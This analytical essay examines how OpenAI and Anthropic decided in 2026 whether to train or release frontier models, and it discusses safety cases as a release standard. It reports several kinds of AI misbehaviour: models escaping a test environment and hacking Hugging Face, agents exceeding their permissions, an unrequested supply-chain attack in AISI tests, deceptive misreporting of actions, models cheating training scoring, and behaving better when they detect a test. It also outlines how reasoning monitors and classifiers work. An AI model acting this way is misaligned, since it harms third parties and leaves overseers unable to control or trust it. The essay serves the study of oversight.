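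In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

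The duty to announce the change is useful, because outsiders would at least know that the standard had dropped. The requirement to be more protective than the careless rival is less reassuring. If the rival's safeguards stopped a hypothetical 20% of attacks, safeguards that stopped 30% would meet the requirement and still be poor. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause for either Astra model. It defended the release of GPT-6 Astra by arguing that the safeguards were sufficient.

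### Four weeks from warning to release

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was still in development and was not involved, but within weeks OpenAI had separate concerns about Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
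| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra, with its strongest cyber features restricted |

OpenAI published its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the morning after it reached its conclusion. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever Astra worked as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own. OpenAI acted because it was unsure, much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

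Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risk. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public for that reason, so the claim is true only of slowing development. OpenAI also started late, having trained Astra to a possibly Critical level before the stricter rules were in place. A threshold that takes effect when a model reaches it will always leave that gap unless the company forecasts that the model will reach it. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* asked whether OpenAI had caught the problem in time or too late.

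The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

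This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as running the models it watches. OpenAI says the overall security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Some of this work is an investment, because later models can use the same systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safety measures were strong enough for it to continue, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore risked falling behind its main rival while preparing for that sale.

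### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company rated Astra Critical and why it still thought the model was safe to release. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

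OpenAI considered two ways such a model could cause harm. A criminal could misuse it, or it could do something unauthorised without being asked. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up these refusals.

To guard against unauthorised behaviour, OpenAI relied on training and on live monitoring that can stop a task. It built a test in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

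Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend that access to more defenders later. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

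### Conflicting evidence about Astra's behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra, and the results look much worse. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real targets depend on. The targets were outside the scope of the task in each case.

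OpenAI found Astra far better behaved than Sol, while AISI found it more than four times as likely to carry out an unauthorised attack. Both findings may be right, because the tests put the models in different situations and OpenAI may have improved Astra after the version AISI tested. AISI also counted completed attacks, which harm the target however rarely a model tries, but which depend on skill as well as inclination. In an invented example, Sol tries to attack in 60% of runs and succeeds in a tenth of those attempts, while Astra tries in 35% and succeeds in five-sixths. This would roughly match AISI's results even though Astra tries less often.

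AISI's figure comes from simulated attacks, and customers get Astra with its classifiers on, so the figure doesn't estimate how the public version behaves. It does suggest that the release depended heavily on those classifiers and on monitoring, and that training alone had not made the model safe.

Astra often recognises that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence either way, according to the AI policy publication Transformer.

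OpenAI had also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. This is good evidence about faults in everyday work but poor evidence about rare and serious ones. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* strongly objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend) from such tasks. OpenAI accepts in the model's system card that not observing a failure doesn't establish reliability, but its launch page calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

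### What GPT-6.1 Astra failed

In September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company then paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. In mid-November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the pause had been brief and the company had only recently resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

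During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, as reporting that GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond its permissions without checking back.

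CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off behind the first fault. OpenAI wants its models to stay within scope but also to avoid "laziness", or giving up when they meet an obstacle. GPT-6.1 was less lazy than earlier models. For example, an agent asked to repair a report might find that it has no permission to open the database. A lazy agent would stop there, and a good one would ask for access. An overly persistent agent might use a password it found in someone's files, and if it then reported only that the repair was complete, the user would never learn about the password.

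OpenAI has not named the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, and it gave no scores or pass marks when it announced the hold. Jain called the bar "extremely high". Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had published some results on how well GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope, so outsiders knew one of the qualities OpenAI was testing. But it does not seem to have published beforehand how well a model had to do. This also limits what the law can achieve, because California's SB 53 can hold a company to its published framework but not to an unpublished pass mark.

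The experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the qualities GPT-6.1 lacked, and that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem.

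Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is partly fair, but every current agent probably oversteps sometimes, including the Astra that OpenAI did release, so what matters is how often it happens and how much damage follows. Baronchelli also noted that the published information doesn't show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm. Carmakers also have to meet brake standards that someone else wrote. Jackson (2026) makes a similar point in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, giving OpenAI credit for the decision but objecting that a private company should not have been the one to make it.

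### Why one passed and the other didn't

OpenAI has not explained in detail why it treated the two models differently, but they had different faults. GPT-6 Astra's main danger was an ability that most customers didn't need, so OpenAI could block it for the public and offer it to a few testers. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, overstepping and misreporting, can occur in almost any task, so OpenAI could not remove them by switching off a single feature. Misreporting also weakens other safeguards, because people who supervise an agent rely partly on its account of what it did.

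OpenAI may also have judged each model mainly against the one before. It supported the release of GPT-6 Astra by showing that the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-6.1 was more deceptive than its predecessor. A rule that no model may behave worse than the last would account for both decisions. The rule is easy to apply, since it only requires running the same tests on both models, and it prevents behaviour from getting slightly worse with each release. But it can't establish that the first model in the series was safe enough. It can also let risk rise, because a model that oversteps as often as its predecessor but is much better at hacking will do more damage.

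The timing probably mattered as well. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was already revising its standards in August. The September disclosures then made overstepping a public embarrassment. The hold seems unlikely to have been a publicity move, although OpenAI announced it a day before its president was due at a White House meeting on AI. The company's annual developer conference was also the next day, and cancelling a major product just before the event where it might have presented it would be an odd way to seek attention.

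Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also a smaller loss than it sounds, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and missed only the difference between the two models. OpenAI lost sales and some of its lead, though it has given no estimate of either.

The test results supported holding back GPT-6.1 Astra more strongly than they supported releasing GPT-6 Astra. A good result is weak evidence of safety when a model may know it is being tested. The model has little reason to behave worse when watched, so a bad result is much stronger evidence of danger.

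### The replacement

OpenAI does not appear to have released GPT-6.1 Astra since then, even to selected users. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update.

The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 as an example of holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards". OpenAI also said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. Its new requirements, which include safety cases, slow releases. OpenAI did not say in the statement whether it might still release GPT-6.1 or whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected version of it.

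GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1. The Russian technology site InfoCity reports that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating in AI self-improvement, and that it has a Critical rating in cybersecurity (*OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception", where a blocker is anything that stops a model from finishing a task. To prove that GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed, OpenAI would have to publish the pass mark and both models' scores on the same tests.

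### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubt that the companies can safely release their strongest models, according to a November 2026 Axios report summarised by Business Today. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions. The unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and researchers have not found reliable ways to control them in internal tests. Some models cheat the scoring used in their training, and some hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations of it. Some staff think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Some also fear that executives will put commercial interests first.

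People who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter, so the account can't show how common these doubts are. But the account fits what the companies say publicly. OpenAI acknowledged in its November statement that during research it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating the models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's additional safety requirements could slow future releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe.

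The Hugging Face breach supports this point. OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out, so holding back their release could not have prevented it. Inside a company, a model has fewer malicious users, but it may have access to sensitive systems, and testers may have turned off its safeguards to measure what it can do. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other internal work in which its models used tools. By November, it monitored all internal deployments in which models used tools.

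A longer hold can add to this risk if staff keep using the model. OpenAI has not said whether its employees use GPT-6.1 Astra. If they do, OpenAI's systems are exposed to a model that oversteps its permissions, and so is any outside system the model reaches.

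## Safety cases: requiring a written argument before release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without saying how unlikely serious harm had to be, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra without saying what scores it would have needed for release. Supporters of safety cases want developers, before releasing a system, to argue in writing and with evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how the method could work for frontier models.

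The developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to release the system. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing. The developer has to list the tests it ran and the good practices it followed, as it might in a system card, and also explain why they make the remaining risk acceptable.

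### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. The model is clearly capable of causing harm, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards will prevent that harm.

| Part | What the developer writes | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The public may use the model for one year, on the developer's own servers, with filters and monitoring on | The release plan |
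| Claim | The chance that the model enables a cyberattack costing over $1 billion that year is below 1 in 1,000 | The three steps below |
| Argument, step 1 | About 100 capable groups will try to misuse the model | Reports on known criminal groups |
| Argument, step 2 (weakest) | Each group has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards | Expert testers made 300 attempts, and all of them failed |
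| Argument, step 3 | Of the groups that get past, 1 in 20 would cause an attack that large | Past attacks and expert opinion |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the weights, and the model attacks nobody unasked | None given |

The argument comes down to one multiplication:

100 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

This is half the limit, but it relies on a figure of 1 in 10,000 that 300 failed attempts can't support. They show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, the chance of a disaster is about 5%, or 50 times the limit. To support the original figure by testing alone, the developer would need about 30,000 failed attempts by testers as skilled as the real attackers. It could instead add a second safeguard, but it would then have to show that whatever defeats the first is unlikely to defeat the second too.

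The other parts also have problems. Governments probably know more than the developer about how many groups would try. The assumptions exclude two serious dangers, one of which occurred when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A reviewer should ask for a separate argument about each danger.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an easier safety case for a model too weak to cause a catastrophe however it is used. The developer sets limits on dangerous abilities and presents test results to show that the model is below them. In the sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools, and must write a new case once improvements use it up.

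*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this arguing from inability. It also discusses three other kinds of argument: that controls will stop the model from doing harm, that the model can be trusted not to do it, and, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider the model safe. A developer that has rated its own model Critical in cybersecurity, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, can't argue from inability about cyberattacks and has to use one of these harder arguments.

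### From nuclear power to frontier AI

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that a system was safe by following detailed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said such rules gave companies too little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

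In several industries, including nuclear power and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before a company can build or operate a facility. In Britain, companies usually have to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Safety cases later spread to defence, aerospace and automated vehicles, including Waymo's. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires one for all the equipment it buys.

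AI researchers took up the idea seriously in 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Good evidence would be hard to get because the accidents that safety cases are supposed to prevent are rare.

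### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the crash, the defence company BAE Systems had drawn it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser.

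Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and wasted the best opportunity to prevent the accident. In his explanation, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. In a later speech, published on the judiciary's website as *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he added that reorganisation and budget cuts had distracted the Ministry of Defence, and that the outsourced work produced a large amount of paper describing the aircraft as safe when it "manifestly was not".

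The Nimrod aircraft had much of what supporters of safety cases ask for, including a written argument and an independent adviser. But it was already in service, and hardly anyone involved seems to have seriously considered that it might be unsafe. An AI company that sets a launch date before testing its model is in a similar position, as OpenAI was when it invited staff to GPT-4o's launch party.

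Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with another kind of written safety argument, the "Risk Case", which Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* says should be succinct, home-grown, proportionate and easy to understand. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but according to Feakins and colleagues the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. "Home-grown" is a sensible requirement for AI too, because the people who built a model are likely to know most about its faults. They may also be the people who most want to release it, so someone else has to check their argument.

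### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, the day it announced the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed requiring a written argument much earlier than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". It said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because of the complex behaviour that emerges as models become more capable.

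Bu Shuqing describes the proposed review in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety case, covering the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour.
2. Someone outside that team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The team has to respond.
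3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI starts its plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissent report is a good safeguard against another Nimrod because it gives someone the job of arguing that the system is unsafe. But the executives with a veto may be under pressure to meet a deadline. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next, reports that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned top executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release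 its models on time. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi suggests giving vetoes to the board and some technical staff. He thinks fully adopting OpenAI's guidelines would be a huge improvement, but doubts it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines rely on listing the remaining risks, an approach MIRI also criticised in earlier safety frameworks.

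The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use a model afterwards, inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a related rule for the whole industry, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, much as Anthropic had cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause.

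### What a written argument adds

To write a safety case, a developer has to say what "safe enough" means. That alone would be a significant change from the vague limits in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed. Outsiders could then object that a limit was too loose, or check whether the evidence supported the claim that a model met it.

A safety case also requires the developer to explain how its evidence fits together. For GPT-6 Astra, a safety case would have required OpenAI to reconcile its own reassuring tests with the UK AI Security Institute's worse results, and to say how much of its argument depended on its cyber classifiers. If someone later found a way around the classifiers, reviewers would know which claims no longer held.

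Safety cases are more flexible than fixed rules because the developer chooses its own methods and has to show that they are good enough. Regulators would struggle to write good rules for systems that change every few months, and Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI have taken years. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit industries with high risks, a few well-funded companies and little agreement about which precautions work. Frontier AI mostly fits that description, though they note that experts disagree about how high the risk is.

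Safety cases also have disadvantages. They take time to write and review, and may be too long, technical or confidential for the public to check. Reviewers may reach different conclusions about similar evidence. A company can usually tell in advance whether it complies with a clear rule, but not whether a reviewer will find its argument convincing.

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches before resigning, thinks the industry needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. Criticising OpenAI's reliance on iterative deployment, he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" (The Business Times, *‘Time for trial and error is over’*). If safety cases were required, developers could still learn from use, but they would first have to argue that whatever goes wrong will be tolerable.

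### Westover's case against

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, criticises a system in which a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. If the auditors aren't convinced, the company has to halt development until it deals with their concerns. Westover agrees that AI development should slow down but thinks this is the wrong way to do it.

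One of Westover's two main objections is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, so companies would carry on much as before but with official approval.

Supporters largely accept his premise. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how far researchers had got a year later. It proposes training a model through debates between AI systems, to teach it to be honest. The safety case then depends on four claims:

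- The model has become good at debating.
- A model that debates well is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest while in use.
- The setting in which people use it can tolerate some errors.

The second claim most needs further proof, because people can win debates dishonestly. According to the paper, the argument would become compelling only if researchers solved several open problems. So developers have some theory of how to make such a case, but no finished case they could use.

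A reviewer who applied the rule faithfully would refuse the release if nobody could make a convincing case for it. Westover is in effect predicting that reviewers won't refuse. The Nimrod case and the *New York Times* report support that prediction. However, OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public while it lacked adequate safeguards. But OpenAI had clear evidence of bad behaviour and was already selling a similar model. Auditors would be under more pressure if the evidence were ambiguous and the company had nothing else to sell.

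We don't know how to show that a model is safe, which is a problem for any release standard. A regulator who sets a risk threshold still needs someone to estimate the risk, and one who sets a pass mark needs a reason to think that models above it are safe. Safety cases also give a company more room to explain away a bad result than a fixed test does, because the company can't argue with a failing score. Buhl and colleagues accept that reviewers may sometimes approve inadequate cases, but reply that fixed rules have loopholes and that companies may find it easier to lobby the people who write rules than those who review cases.

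Westover's other main objection is that checks at deployment come too late. He compares relying on them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Even if a company had a magic box that always correctly predicted whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, he argues, thieves could steal the company's methods and build a dangerous model themselves. Slowing down now also makes international agreement easier, because it shows that a company is serious, while a promise to stop later is hard for others to believe.

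This objection applies to every standard that takes effect only at release, however strict. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses it by requiring the argument before training continues. That would help if a model attacks other companies during its training, but it may not help against the theft of research ideas, which can be stolen from a company even if it trains nothing dangerous.

Westover also worries that companies would avoid tests in which their models might misbehave, such as cybersecurity evaluations, so the public would know less about what the models can do. Any standard that penalises bad results creates this incentive. Safety cases should create a weaker incentive than most standards if reviewers treat a missing test as a gap in the argument.

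He considers two further problems minor. The first is favouritism: auditors with no clear standard might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. This is mainly a problem with safety cases, because a fixed rule leaves less to the auditor's judgement. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish guidance, explain individual decisions and undergo audits themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi, but smaller developers might not trust a body founded by their largest competitors to treat them fairly.

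Westover's other concern is that safety cases might hold systems back for too long, which would delay their benefits and could let an adversary build powerful AI first. This is compatible with his prediction that auditors will approve too much, because when nobody knows what a good argument looks like, auditors could reject or accept almost every case, depending on how cautious they are. Any strict standard risks excessive delay, and so do the waiting periods and computing limits that Westover prefers, which would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

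### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, support safety cases but think AI researchers are using them badly. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system goes out of use. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy, when the developer tests a finished model and argues that it found nothing unacceptable. Aircraft engineers rely on tests too, but also on the careful decisions they made throughout development. The York researchers think an AI developer should do the same, for example by explaining how it changed training to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

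They also find basic mistakes in published examples. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. In the worked example above, the same mistake would be to list the 300 failed attempts and conclude that the model was safe. A reviewer would have no calculation to check, and might not notice that the tests can't support a limit lower than 1%.

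Researchers could correct most of these faults, because the faults are in how they have applied the method. But the faults weaken AI researchers' common argument that safety cases are worth trying because nuclear power and aviation use them successfully. As Feakins and colleagues point out, that record is little evidence that safety cases will work for AI if AI researchers borrow the name and leave out the methods behind it.

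Some AI researchers reject safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They think his criticism fits AI versions of safety cases better than the original method.

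OpenAI's guidelines address part of the engineers' criticism by moving the safety argument into training, although they cover only one stage of training. Clymer and colleagues had also said that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions. But starting earlier helps only if developers understand how their choices affect a model. An aircraft engineer can usually calculate how a thicker part will change a wing's strength, whereas OpenAI did not foresee how its April 2025 changes would affect GPT-4o.

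## Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026

Whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after building it, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model before building it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data.

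Amodei announced the delay and two other restrictions in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment before training it. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no actual or suspected security incident prompted the delay.

| Measure | What Anthropic has stopped | What continues | How long |
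| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January |
| Waiting period | Using a new model that advances the frontier to help make future models more capable | Work on alignment, security and safety | 14 days after training each such model |
| Release hold | General release of some new frontier models | Sales of models already released | Until its filters against misuse improve |

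The first restriction is less strict than it sounds, because some research continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

### Which models Anthropic is holding

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He did not name the models there or say when the pause began.

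The hold can't cover every new model, because Anthropic had released two on 9 November. It released Fable 5.2 to the public with filters on cybersecurity and biology. It gave vetted organisations Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

The hold most likely applies to models more capable than these. Amodei explained that Anthropic's filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's filters as robust as those of Fable 5.1, although they block about 55% fewer requests. It apparently thought them good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for more capable models. It might also have started the hold after 9 November. In either case, customers kept access to everything they already had.

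Anthropic has put off training a new model for six weeks, so that model doesn't exist yet. Separately, it limited its own staff's use of a finished frontier model while it tested that model further and strengthened its monitoring. Some coverage treated the two decisions as one, as if Anthropic had a finished model and needed six weeks to add safeguards.

Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also deliberately kept some of Fable 5.2's AI-research skills at the level of Claude Opus 5.5 during training, because those skills could directly speed up AI development.

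### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei had first called for slower progress in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

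METR later found some support for the first reason. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that performance on well-specified tasks may be a poor measure of how useful a model is to customers.

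Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk, but even one year is more than eight times as long as the six-week delay.

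He proposed three steps in September: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's government called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic has taken the first step by bringing in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

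### Why he rejects a full pause

In November, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The first of these reasons would no longer apply if China agreed to stop too, but the other two still would. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

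Zvi also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't. This is a serious gap. A promise to stop is a kind of release standard, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it without knowing what evidence would require it to stop. In February, the company dropped its general pledge to pause, partly because test results had become so hard to interpret.

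### Five principles for legislation

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law for frontier developers built on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
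3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably.
5. **Pacing.** An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

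The fourth principle concerns recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI. Amodei regards it as a spectrum. At one end, companies already use models to filter data and write code. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. He compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it gives people time to study a new model before that model speeds up the next round of research.

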